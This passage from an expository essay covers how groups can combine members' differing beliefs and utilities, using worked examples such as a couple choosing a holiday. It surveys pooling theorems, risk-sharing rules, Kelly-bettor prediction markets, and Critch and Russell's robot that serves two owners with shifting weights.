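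A member who draws black thinks there is a 90% chance that the other did too, which would make the total zero, so this member gives "even" a 90% chance. A member who draws white gives it only 10%, because an even total now requires a second white ball. If both members report that "even" is less likely than "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white. The total is then two, so "even" is certain, although both members give it a 10% chance and the average of their probabilities is also 10%.

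Suppose the two members will share the winnings from a bet on "even" or "odd". Both want money, assign the same probability to "odd", and want to bet on it, but they are bound to lose. Neither screening test detects the mistake, because the members share a belief that justifies the bet.

*Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) calls a similar problem complementary ignorance. Someone draws a card from a deck with one joker. Alice and Bob both initially assign a 49% chance to a red suit, 49% to a black suit and 2% to the joker. They can bet together on a suit card or on the joker. Alice then learns privately that the card isn't from a black suit, and Bob learns that it isn't from a red one.

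| | Red suit | Joker | Black suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Bob | 0% | 4% | 96% |

Alice and Bob each think there is a 96% chance that a card is not the joker, so both want to bet that it isn't. But Alice has ruled out black cards and Bob has ruled out red ones, so their combined information shows that the card is the joker. Averaging their probabilities would still give the joker only a 4% chance.

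One objection is that a group should first combine the beliefs its members held before they received private information, then update on everything they have learned. That gives the right answer here. Mongin and Pivato reply that the line between prior beliefs and later information is partly a matter of convention, and that the beliefs people bring to real decisions usually already reflect some information.

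A group can reduce this risk by having its members exchange evidence before it relies on their agreement. In the urn example, once the members hear each other's reports, each infers that the other drew white, and both become certain of "even". Mongin conjectures that, for any fixed number of such exchanges, there are cases where the members would still agree on the wrong answer. Sharing evidence also doesn't settle what to do about people like Nadia and Tom, who may have the same information and still disagree about the match.

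## Choosing a rule that merges beliefs and utilities

Suppose Nadia and Tom have told each other everything they know and still disagree about the match. To act as one expected-utility maximizer, they have to replace the full Pareto condition with a weaker one. Economists have proposed several, which lead to different rules.

To compare these rules, suppose a travel agent offers the couple a cup deal, which sends them to a resort if the team wins and to a hostel if it loses. Each of them values the resort at 9 and the hostel at 1. As before, Nadia gives the team an 80% chance of winning and Tom gives it 20%.

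| | If the team wins | If it loses | Nadia expects | Tom expects | Total utility after a win | Total utility after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Lake | Lake | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Coast | Coast | Coast | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hopeful plan | Coast | City | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Cup deal | Resort | Hostel | 7.4 | 2.6 | 18 | 2 |

If the couple added up each partner's expected utility, it would choose the hopeful plan, worth 16, but the couple wouldn't be an expected-utility maximizer.

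### Averaging the beliefs

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) apply Pareto indifference only to acts whose outcomes depend on events to which all members assign the same probability. This condition doesn't cover the hopeful plan, but it does cover a plan for Nadia and Tom to go to the coast if their spinner lands on red and to the city otherwise, because they both think red has a 70% chance.

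This condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probability for every event is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Averaging probabilities this way is called linear pooling.

The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because acts like the spinner plan are lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. The same condition also constrains the group's beliefs, which is more surprising. The proof assumes that everyone can divide events into ever less likely pieces. A theorem of Lyapunov then implies that for any two events, there is a third whose probability is halfway between theirs for every member and for the group.

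1. Take an event that every member considers 50% likely, and two outcomes that the group doesn't find equally good, say the coast and the city. Every member is indifferent between "coast if it happens, city if not" and the reverse. The group must be indifferent too, so it also considers the event 50% likely.
2. Suppose each member considers events E and F equally likely, but the group considers E more likely. Take an event halfway between E and not-F. Every member gives it 50%, because the probabilities of F and not-F add up to one. The group gives it more than 50%, which contradicts step 1. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the list of the members' probabilities for it.
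3. An event that is halfway between two others for every member is also halfway between them for the group. As in Harsanyi's proof, a function that respects mixing in this way is linear. The weights add up to one because everyone gives a certain event probability one.

With equal weights, Nadia and Tom give the team a 50% chance. The cup deal is then worth 10, the same as the coast and the hopeful plan, so they again go to the lake, even though they both prefer the hopeful plan.

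Gilboa and colleagues defend overruling such preferences with the example of a duel. Winning is worth 1 to each gentleman, losing −5 and not fighting 0. Each is at least 85% sure of winning, so each expects at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 and prefers to fight. But if society adds up their utilities with equal weights, the duel is worth −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

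The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which affect the couple's choice. If Nadia's beliefs get more than about 71% of the weight, the couple's probability of a win is above 62.5%, and the couple takes the cup deal. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, and some may be negative. A couple that adopts all of Nadia's beliefs and utilities also satisfies the condition. Gilboa and colleagues worried that a government might cite the impossibility theorems as an excuse for ignoring minorities, but their own rule also permits ignoring them unless stronger conditions make all the weights positive.

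### Fixing the weights

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, objects that a theorem with free weights may place no restriction on the group's utility function. If a group has at least as many members as there are outcomes, typically every possible utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

Brandl therefore looks for a rule that covers every combination of preferences the members might have, and adds conditions on how the group's ranking may change when the members' preferences change. The result depends mostly on two of these conditions.

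- **Restricted monotonicity** concerns a member who starts out indifferent between all acts and then forms preferences. Suppose the group was indifferent between f and g, and this member now prefers f. If the member's new beliefs give the outcomes of each act the same chances as the group's old beliefs did, the group must now prefer f.
- **Independence of redundant acts** concerns sets of acts that cover everything the members could get, in the sense that for any other act, the set contains one that every member finds equally good. The group's ranking within such a set must not depend on the members' preferences about acts outside it.

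The other four conditions are milder. If every member is indifferent among all options, so is the group. No member can impose their beliefs on the group. Small changes in the members' preferences don't cause jumps in the group's. It doesn't matter which member has which preferences.

Brandl proves that only one rule meets these six conditions, except for groups in which every two members' utilities are the same or exactly opposed. Under this rule, the group averages the beliefs of all members who aren't indifferent among all options. It then scales each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, a method called relative utilitarianism.

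If camping, which Tom hates, is again a possible outcome, the coast scores 1.5 and the lake 1.4, as before. The hopeful plan and the cup deal score 1.25 each, so the couple goes to the coast. Brandl's proof assumes a group of at least three members and at least four outcomes. A couple can still use the formula, but Brandl leaves open whether the six conditions require them to.

### Trying out each other's beliefs

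Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, use a condition that applies even when members agree on no probabilities. As Kurata and Nakamura explain it, if every member finds act f at least as good as act g under every member's beliefs, the group must find f at least as good. Rosa and Sam's insurance contract failed a test of this kind.

Billot and Qu prove that this condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately, with no negative weights. Nadia and Tom's case shows why one direction holds. If they average their beliefs and add their utilities, the couple's value for an act is half the sum of four numbers: Nadia's expected utility under her own beliefs and under Tom's, and Tom's expected utility under his own beliefs and under Nadia's. The hopeful plan's numbers are 8, 2, 8 and 2, so it is worth 10. The lake's are all 6, so it is worth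 12. An act that is better on all four numbers has a higher total.

The condition still applies to some agreements between people with different beliefs and slightly different tastes. Suppose the travel agent replaces the hostel with a cabin worth 5.6 to Nadia and 5.5 to Tom. Even if the team has only a 20% chance, the new deal is worth 6.28 to Nadia and 6.2 to Tom, so both prefer it to the lake under either person's beliefs. The couple must therefore prefer it too.

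### Leaving the group's beliefs open

Linear pooling can produce badly wrong probabilities when members have private information, as in the example of Alice and Bob's joker. Gilboa and colleagues' condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies to bets on any event whose probability the members agree on.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, give an example in which private information leads people to agree on a probability. Two members and a planner start with different probabilities for an event, between 83% and 90%. Each then learns something privately, and all three revise their probability to 75%. But any two of them could rule the event out by combining what they learned.

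Pivato and Tchouante argue that forming a group's beliefs is a problem about evidence, while weighing its members' utilities is an ethical problem, so we shouldn't expect one theorem to solve both. For utilities, they use events on which people with very different beliefs almost agree. Nadia and Tom may disagree about whether tomorrow's noon temperature will be above 20 degrees, but both will give about a 10% chance that its sixth decimal digit is a 7. If their beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible temperatures, their probabilities for later digits approach 10%. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree on the odds at roulette without knowing exactly how the wheel produces its results.

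Their condition concerns pairs of acts that depend on such digits. If every member prefers one act to the other once the digits are late enough, the group must not end up with the opposite preference. As long as all members rank some pair of lotteries the same way, the condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members', with no negative weights. Private information hardly matters, because learning that tomorrow will be warm doesn't help anyone guess the later digits.

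The group can still use any probabilities. It could use geometric pooling, which multiplies the members' probabilities instead of averaging them, or adopt an outsider's probabilities. If Nadia and Tom adopt a forecaster's 90% chance of a win and weight their utilities equally, the cup deal has an expected utility of 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 2 = 16.4, and they take it.

That may be sensible if the forecaster knows more about football than they do. But the couple now also prefers the cup deal to a spinner with an 85% chance of the resort and a 15% chance of the hostel. Nadia and Tom both prefer the spinner, since neither thinks the team has more than an 80% chance. Both would rather have the resort than the hostel, so the couple can't dismiss their agreement as a product of conflicting aims.

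Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for groups that want to tie their beliefs to their members'. It applies to acts with the same two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks in the same order. If everyone has precise probabilities, the condition is equivalent to linear pooling and places no further limit on the group's utilities. A group can adopt either condition without the other. But the belief condition brings back the problem with the joker, since Alice and Bob both want to win their bet.

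### Keeping a range of probabilities

A group that can't justify any single probability might keep several. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, consider a European climate policy. Suppose the French government puts the chance of warming reaching 4°C under the policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. As with Nadia and Tom's vague probabilities, the full Pareto condition limits the European Commission to the overlap, from 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, there would be no overlap.

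Danan and colleagues therefore restrict the condition to common-taste acts, whose possible outcomes all members value in the same way, up to scale and zero point. The lake and the cup deal are common-taste acts for Nadia and Tom. The group must then use a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and every probability in its set must be an average of probabilities that members accept. The Commission can use any part of the range from 10% to 60%, even if the French range is only 10% to 30%. If it picks a single probability, it is an expected-utility maximizer that uses linear pooling.

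Suppose instead that Nadia and Tom keep the whole range of probabilities from 20% to 80%, with equal weights on their utilities. They rank one option above another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range and better at some. At every probability in the range, the lake is worth 12 and the coast and the hopeful plan are each worth 10, so they reject the coast and the hopeful plan. But the cup deal is worth between 5.2 and 14.8, depending on the chance of a win. It is better than the lake if that chance is above 62.5% and worse if it is below. Their range includes probabilities on both sides of 62.5%, so they leave the lake and the cup deal unranked.

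Raising the lake's total to 12.5 moves the break-even point only to about 66%, and the couple still can't rank the lake and the cup deal. If they had found the two equally good, a slightly nicer lake would have beaten the cup deal. An expected-utility maximizer can rank any two acts, so the couple no longer counts as one.

Nadia and Tom still have to go somewhere. Danan and colleagues show that, under a mild continuity condition, any consistent way of completing the ranking values each act f at

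α(f) × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α(f)) × (highest expected utility of f),

where α(f) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how cautiously the group treats that act. If the couple uses the same α for every act, it takes the cup deal when α is below about 0.29 and goes to the lake when α is higher.

Completing the ranking doesn't necessarily make the couple an expected-utility maximizer. With α = 1, the cup deal is worth 5.2, and so is a reverse deal that gives the resort after a loss and the hostel after a win. A fair coin toss between the deals gives an even chance of the resort whoever wins, which is worth 10. An expected-utility maximizer never values a coin toss between two options more than both options.

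The common-taste condition limits how wide the group's set of probabilities can be, but not how narrow. Kurata and Nakamura get a lower limit from their rule about reserved judgment, under which the group can't find f at least as good as g if no member does. They apply this rule only to common-taste acts and prove that, however one probability is picked from each member's set, the group's set must contain some average of those picked.

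For example, suppose a reform is worth 30 to both Ann and Bob in a good state and −70 to both in a bad one, while the status quo is worth 0. The reform is at least as good as the status quo only if the good state has a probability of at least 70%. Ann's range for this probability is 60% to 80% and Bob's is 20% to 30%, so neither finds the reform at least as good. A group that used only Ann's highest figure, 80%, would favour the reform, which the condition forbids. The group needs at least one probability between 30% and 60%. It can use 45% alone, which makes it an expected-utility maximizer.

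The group loses this freedom to settle on a single probability if the members' ranges overlap. If Ann's range were 40% to 80% and Bob's 20% to 60%, the group would have to keep every probability from 40% to 60%, since both members could pick the same one and the average would equal it. Members who partly agree can therefore force the group to leave acts unranked, which doesn't happen when their ranges are far apart and the group settles on one probability.

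In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) prove a similar result for members who know the odds but are unsure what they want. For every way of picking one utility function from each member's set, the group must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked. If Nadia and Tom are both unsure between the same two utility functions, the couple's set must include both, so the couple can't rank every lottery.

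A group that doubts all its members' beliefs may not average them. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, studies a planner who accepts a common-taste condition but fears that every member's probabilities are somewhat wrong. The condition permits averages, but this planner adopts the beliefs of a single member, who becomes a probability dictator, while still adding up everyone's utilities. The planner regards an average as a statistical artefact with less knowledge behind it than the members' own models.

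### The rules side by side

The choices in the last column assume equal weights on the members' utilities, or on their scaled utilities in Brandl's case.

| Rule | Condition kept | Unanimous preferences it can override | One expected-utility maximizer? | Nadia and Tom's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up what each member expects | Full Pareto | None | No, if members differ in both beliefs and tastes | Hopeful plan |
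| Gilboa and colleagues: average beliefs, add weighted utilities | Pareto indifference where members agree on the probabilities | Those that depend on disputed probabilities | Yes | Lake, if their beliefs count equally |
| Brandl: average beliefs equally, add scaled utilities | Restricted monotonicity and five others | Those that depend on disputed probabilities | Yes | Coast |
| Billot and Qu: average beliefs and utilities, no negative weights | Pareto for preferences that hold under every member's beliefs | Those that fail under some member's beliefs | Yes | Lake, if their beliefs count equally |
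| Pivato and Tchouante: add weighted utilities, take beliefs from anywhere | Pareto for almost-objective uncertainty | Most that depend on ordinary events, even if tastes agree | Yes, if it adopts one probability | Cup deal, at the forecaster's 90% |
| Danan and colleagues: keep a set of averaged probabilities | Pareto for common-taste acts | Those that combine different tastes with different beliefs | Only if it narrows the set to one probability | Lake or cup deal, unranked |
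| Kurata and Nakamura: keep an average for every combination of beliefs | Shared refusals to call a common-taste act at least as good | Those that combine different tastes with different beliefs | Only if one probability fits every combination | Depends on the probabilities they keep |
| Kurata and Nakamura: keep a weighted sum for every combination of utilities | Shared refusals to call a lottery at least as good | None reversed, but it may leave some pairs unranked | Only if one utility function fits every combination | Doesn't apply, because they dispute the odds |

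## Letting members bet on their disagreements

Every rule discussed so far that makes Nadia and Tom one expected-utility maximizer can override a preference they share. Members who divide money may be able to avoid this by betting with each other. If Nadia and Tom own a risky venture together, Nadia can take more of the proceeds when their team wins and Tom can take more when it loses. Under some conditions, the pair then ranks ventures by one probability function and one utility function for the total payoff.

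### One utility function for the total

Let member i's share zᵢ(x, s) depend on the state s as well as on the total payoff x. When members disagree, Borch's condition for an efficient division includes each member's own probability for the state:

a₁p₁(s)u₁′(z₁) = … = aₙpₙ(s)uₙ′(zₙ) = μ(x, s).

The common value μ(x, s) is the gain in weighted expected utility from one more dollar in state s when the group's total is x. For a single expected-utility maximizer, this gain is the probability of s times the marginal utility of money at x. So with fixed weights, the group acts as a single expected-utility maximizer exactly when μ is a function of s alone times a function of x alone.

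Amershi and Stoeckenius give an example with two partners, here called Ida and Max, who both have logarithmic utility. The state is a number s between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of an oil field that turns out to be productive. Ida considers every value equally likely, so her probability density is 1 everywhere. Max considers high values more likely, with density 2s. With equal weights, the condition is 1/z₁ = 2s/z₂. Ida therefore gets x/(1 + 2s), Max gets 2sx/(1 + 2s), and

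μ = (1 + 2s)/x = (2/x) × (½ + s).

The pair acts as one agent whose utility is 2 ln x (marginal utility 2/x) and whose probability density for s is ½ + s, the average of the partners' densities. Ida gets 83% of the money if s is 0.1 and 36% if s is 0.9.

The same approach fails if Max's utility is the square root of his money. The condition becomes 1/z₁ = s/√z₂, and μ no longer splits into two factors. The last column of this table compares the value of an extra dollar in two states.

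| Total | Ida's share at s = ¼ | Ida's share at s = ½ | Value of an extra dollar at s = ½, relative to s = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 67% | 1.29 |
| 24 | 55% | 33% | 1.65 |
| 2,400 | 8% | 4% | 1.96 |

For an expected-utility maximizer, the last column would be the ratio of the two states' probabilities, so it would be the same in every row. Ida thinks this ratio is 1 and Max thinks it is 2. The pair acts more on Ida's belief when the total is small and more on Max's when the total is large, because Max then has most of the money.

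### Wilson's theorem and its correction

Wilson's 1968 paper states that a group whose members disagree acts as one agent if and only if, in each state, every member's share is a linear function of the total. Ida and Max's logarithmic version meets this condition, since in any given state each gets a fixed fraction of every dollar.

In 1983 Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected the theorem by showing that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary. In their counterexample, Ida and Max have utility ½ ln x each, and a third partner, Ruth, has utility 2√x and density ½ + s. Ida and Max together act like one partner with logarithmic utility and density ½ + s. Ruth shares those beliefs, and partners who share beliefs can always act as one once their weights are fixed, so all three can act as one. But their shares aren't linear. Ruth gets 4 when the total is 6 and 16 when the total is 20.

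This group has to form in the right order, because Max and Ruth could not act as one agent without Ida. Amershi and Stoeckenius compare this to recruiting investors. Ida and Max could issue a prospectus that gives one joint belief and one joint utility function, and Ruth would need to know nothing else. If Max and Ruth tried to recruit Ida, their prospectus would have to describe each of them separately.

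Linear shares are necessary if the group must be an expected-utility maximizer whatever its members believe. A designer who doesn't know the members' beliefs in advance therefore needs members with HARA utility and a common slope of risk tolerance. Linear shares are also necessary in a group of two members who disagree, so Wilson's theorem is correct for pairs.

### How attitudes to risk determine the group's beliefs

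Ida and Max's joint belief is an average because their utilities are logarithmic. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/zᵢ, so zᵢ = aᵢpᵢ(s)/μ. The shares add up to x, which gives

μ = [a₁p₁(s) + … + aₙpₙ(s)]/x.

If the weights sum to one, the group has logarithmic utility and pools its members' beliefs linearly, with the same weights it uses for their utilities.

Exponential utility leads to geometric pooling instead. Let member i have risk tolerance Tᵢ and let T be the sum of the tolerances.

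1. Marginal utility is proportional to e^(−zᵢ/Tᵢ). Taking logarithms of Borch's condition gives zᵢ = Tᵢ[ln pᵢ(s) − ln μ] plus a constant.
2. Adding up the shares gives x = T₁ ln p₁(s) + … + Tₙ ln pₙ(s) − T ln μ plus a constant.
3. Solving for μ shows that it is proportional to e^(−x/T) × p₁(s)^(T₁/T) × … × pₙ(s)^(Tₙ/T).

The group has exponential utility with risk tolerance T. Its probability for a state is proportional to the product of the members' probabilities, each raised to that member's share of the total risk tolerance. The weights aᵢ affect only the constants, so they don't influence the group's beliefs.

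If the partner with a tolerance of 20,000 dollars gives an event an 80% chance and the bolder partner, with a tolerance of 30,000, gives it 20%, geometric pooling with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives the pair a probability of about 43%. The partners still split every venture 40 to 60, but they also make a side bet in which the more cautious partner wins about 18,900 dollars if the event occurs and loses about 14,300 if it doesn't. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that with exponential utility the best side bet is the same whichever venture the group takes. But partners with logarithmic utility have to bet more when the total is larger.

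A market can produce this bet without anyone calculating μ. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, let people with exponential utility trade tickets that pay a dollar if an event occurs. At price p, someone who gives the event probability q buys

T × ln[q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q))]

tickets, or sells if this number is negative. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the geometric pool, 43 cents for the two partners. The weights in a pool usually represent expertise, which is hard to measure, and Pennock and Wellman suggest risk tolerance as a substitute, because people who tolerate more risk back their beliefs with more money. But a rich gambler may tolerate a lot of risk without knowing much. A member who is certain of something would also bet without limit, and the pool would adopt that certainty.

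Members with logarithmic utility act as one agent only after they have fixed their weights. Suppose an optimist gives an event an 80% chance, a pessimist gives it 40%, and together they have 600 dollars. A venture would add 300 dollars if the event occurs and lose 300 if it doesn't. The pair's utility from x dollars is ln x, so the pair should accept if it gives the event a probability above about 63%. With equal weights, the pair's probability is 60%, and it declines. If the optimist's weight is twice the pessimist's, the pair's probability is 67%, and it accepts.

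Whether the venture is good for the pair depends on who gets most of the money, as it did for Lena and Otto. Rosing (1970), in *The Formation of Groups for Cooperative Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied when a group can rank its options without this problem, and showed that if members disagree, they can do so only if they all have exponential utility. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove the stronger result that in all other groups with conflicting beliefs, the problem arises at almost every division of wealth. Such groups may accept a lottery over two gambles even though they would reject each gamble on its own. Common HARA utility is therefore enough for a group that has settled its weights, but a group that wants to choose ventures first and settle the weights later needs exponential utility.

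### A market that updates like a Bayesian

When logarithmic members bet repeatedly, their changing wealth changes the group's beliefs. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock study traders who follow the Kelly criterion, choosing the bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. They prove that the market price of a ticket that pays one dollar if an event happens is the average of the traders' probabilities for that event, weighted by wealth.

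Suppose the optimist and the pessimist start with 300 dollars each, so the price is 0.6. The optimist spends 150 dollars on 250 tickets that pay if the event occurs. The pessimist spends 100 dollars, at 40 cents each, on 250 tickets that pay if it doesn't.

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Ratio | Price for the next such event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 300 | 300 | 1 to 1 | 0.60 |
| If the event occurs | 400 | 200 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
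| If it doesn't | 150 | 450 | 1 to 3 | 0.50 |

A single Bayesian might start out thinking it equally likely that the event has an 80% chance each time and that it has a 40% chance each time. This person gives the first event a 60% chance. If it occurs, Bayes' rule makes the 80% hypothesis twice as likely as the other, and the probability of the next event rises to 67%. The market's probabilities change in the same way, although neither trader has changed their mind.

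This holds for any number of traders. If the event occurs, a trader with wealth wᵢ who gave it probability pᵢ ends up with wᵢpᵢ/p, where p is the price. Wealth shares therefore change according to Bayes' rule, with each trader's share of total wealth as the prior probability that this trader is right.

Betting would also have solved the problem of the two walkers, whose average forecast violated Bayes' rule. The first gave "no snow" a 20% chance and the second gave it 80%. If they had started with equal wealth and bet on snow like this, the second would have had four times as much money as the first once they heard that it wouldn't snow. The wealth-weighted probability of rain would then have been 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6, as Bayes' rule requires.

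Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that the market can't do much worse than its best trader. They measure error by log loss, the sum of ln(1/q) over all rounds, where q is the probability given to what actually happened. The market's total loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. This is because a trader who predicts better than the market gains wealth from the other traders, and no trader's share can exceed the whole. With 100 equally rich traders, the excess is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, for any number of rounds and any outcomes.

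A simulation gave 100 traders equal wealth and random fixed beliefs about an event whose true chance was 50%. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the fraction of rounds in which the event had occurred. After 15 rounds, 10 of which had produced the event, wealth was concentrated among traders with beliefs near two thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign after seeing the same results, having initially considered every possible chance equally likely.

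Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader bets like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the trader's own and the market price. In their simulations, when all the traders staked one fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating and weighted recent rounds more than earlier ones, unlike a Bayesian estimate of a constant chance. So the market as a whole matches the single Bayesian only if the traders bet the full amount.

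### Bets inside a shared plan

People can also bet with things other than money, through the instructions they give someone who acts for them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

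Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. (This bet would fail the no-betting test, because no shared belief would make both prefer it to splitting.)

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, with fixed weights, can't carry out this plan. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's share of the weight is below a third, gives it all to Alice if her share is above two thirds, and splits it if her share is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, it can break ties by colour, but one owner still expects at most 20.

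Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal plan has to change the weights as evidence comes in. After observations o, the robot should choose the action that maximizes

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂],

where w₁ and w₂ are the initial weights, Pⱼ(o) is the probability that owner j gave to those observations, given the robot's earlier actions, and Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is what owner j would now expect from the action. The robot uses each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner, and gives more weight to the owner who predicted better. With equal initial weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

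Disagreement doesn't always lead to a bet. If Alice gave red a 60% chance and Bob gave it 40%, the same bet would be worth only 18 to each. Under the formula, the weights would then be only 3 to 2, so the robot would split the cake. If the owners had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

The proof combines the owners' two decision problems into one. In the mixed problem, a hidden coin with chances w₁ and w₂ decides whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility counts, or as Bob believes and his utility counts. A plan's expected utility is then w₁ times the utility Alice expects from it plus w₂ times the utility Bob expects from it. By the convex-set argument used for single choices, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes such a sum for some weights, so it is optimal for the mixed problem with those weights. A robot that solves the mixed problem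 treats the colour of the cake as evidence about the coin, and updating on that evidence by Bayes' rule produces the changing weights.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls the coin a fiction that ties facts to values. A red cake is not evidence that Alice's wishes are morally better, but Critch speculates that a person who followed such a mixture might feel they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

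Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) simulated such an agent in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using a small grid representing a frozen lake. The agent served two people, whom they call principals. One wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping in an unintended direction.

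When moves in fact always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move reduced the second principal's relative weight by a fifth. After eight successes in a row, that weight was about 17% of its initial value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. On a lake where moves could slip, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. The simulation shows how the formula works in a simple case, where the agent always knew its position and the programmers supplied both principals' beliefs.

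### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

A group that settles bets in this way can respect every unanimous preference and still have a single probability function, because its utilities depend on the state. With equal weights, the robot's owners can jointly assign a 50% probability to the cake being red. Their joint utility function is then 0.9U₁ + 0.1U₂ if the cake is red and 0.1U₁ + 0.9U₂ if it is green. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a single utility function that applies in both states.

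Nadia and Tom can do the same with their holiday. They can give their team a 50% chance of winning and count Nadia's utility four times as much as Tom's after a win and a quarter as much after a loss. They then choose the hopeful plan, which both prefer to the lake. But as usual with state-dependent utility, their choices don't reveal what they believe as a couple. They would make the same choices if they gave the team an 80% chance, always gave Nadia's utility the same weight, and counted Tom's sixteen times as much after a loss as after a win.

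Ida and Max seem to do better, since 2 ln x is the same in every state, though it applies only to totals. In ranking particular divisions of the money, the pair would care more about Ida's share when s is low and more about Max's when s is high. An efficient division takes this into account before the pair compares ventures. With logarithmic utility, the only remaining effect is a bonus in each state that is the same for every venture, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

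An outsider can therefore treat Ida and Max as one ordinary expected-utility maximizer when looking only at which ventures they accept, but not when also looking at who gets the money. Nadia and Tom have no total to divide, because a holiday on the coast isn't a quantity they can split differently after a win than after a loss.

### What the bets require

The members must agree on their bets before they learn the result, and somebody must be able to enforce the bets. The result must also become known whatever the group does, as Pratt and Zeckhauser assume. Partners can't settle a bet on how much oil a field contains if they decide not to drill. They also can't safely bet on something that one of them can influence.

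Critch and Russell also assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice merely suspected that Bob had seen the cake, she would want to learn what he knew before betting against him. Critch suggests that an owner might give up some weight in exchange for that information.

Owners may also misreport their beliefs, and the cake example shows that they can gain by it. One referee of the simulation paper had hoped that the formula would discourage misreporting, since it rewards accurate predictions. Suppose Alice says that red has a 50% chance when she really thinks it is 90%, and Bob is honest. With equal initial weights, the robot still gives her the whole cake if it is red. If it is green, her weight is now 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. Splitting the cake then scores 28 and giving it all to Bob scores 27, so the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29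 instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob expects only 18, less than if they had agreed to share.

Plain averaging has a similar problem. If the optimist and the pessimist each want the group's probability to be as close as possible to their own, the optimist will report 100% and the pessimist 0%, so the average will be 50% instead of 60%. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) proves that, when members have logarithmic payoffs, the reports they settle on correspond to the equilibrium of a parimutuel betting market, in which the winners share the pool of stakes. Traders in a large market have less reason to misrepresent their beliefs than members of a couple or a small committee, because no single trader can move the price much.

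The members also have to choose the initial weights. Giving Alice all the weight is Pareto optimal too, but Bob would then do better to buy his own robot. Another referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer result to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

Finally, the members must keep to the plan after one of them has lost. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would rather split it. Desai and colleagues tracked how a losing principal's expectations change by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times from each point, using that principal's beliefs. The principal who wanted goal 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned, then expected much less. The principal who wanted goal 1 lost hope after the first slip and had nothing more to gain from letting the agent continue. Losing principals may therefore be tempted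 to stop cooperating.

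## Keeping the group consistent as it learns and as time passes

Even a group with one probability function and one utility function can go back on its plans, as the two walkers did. This can happen when the members learn something, or when time passes and some are less patient than others.

### News before a duel

Dietrich illustrates the first problem with a new version of the duel. Either the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon and would win with it. Winning is worth 1 to each man and not fighting is worth 0. Losing is worth −5 to the first and 0 to the second, who doesn't mind dying. Both then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. The first three columns give the probabilities before they learn this.

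| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has better weapon | Value of duel before news | Value after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Pair, linear pooling | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Pair, geometric pooling | 50% | 12% | 37% | −0.74 | 0.01 |

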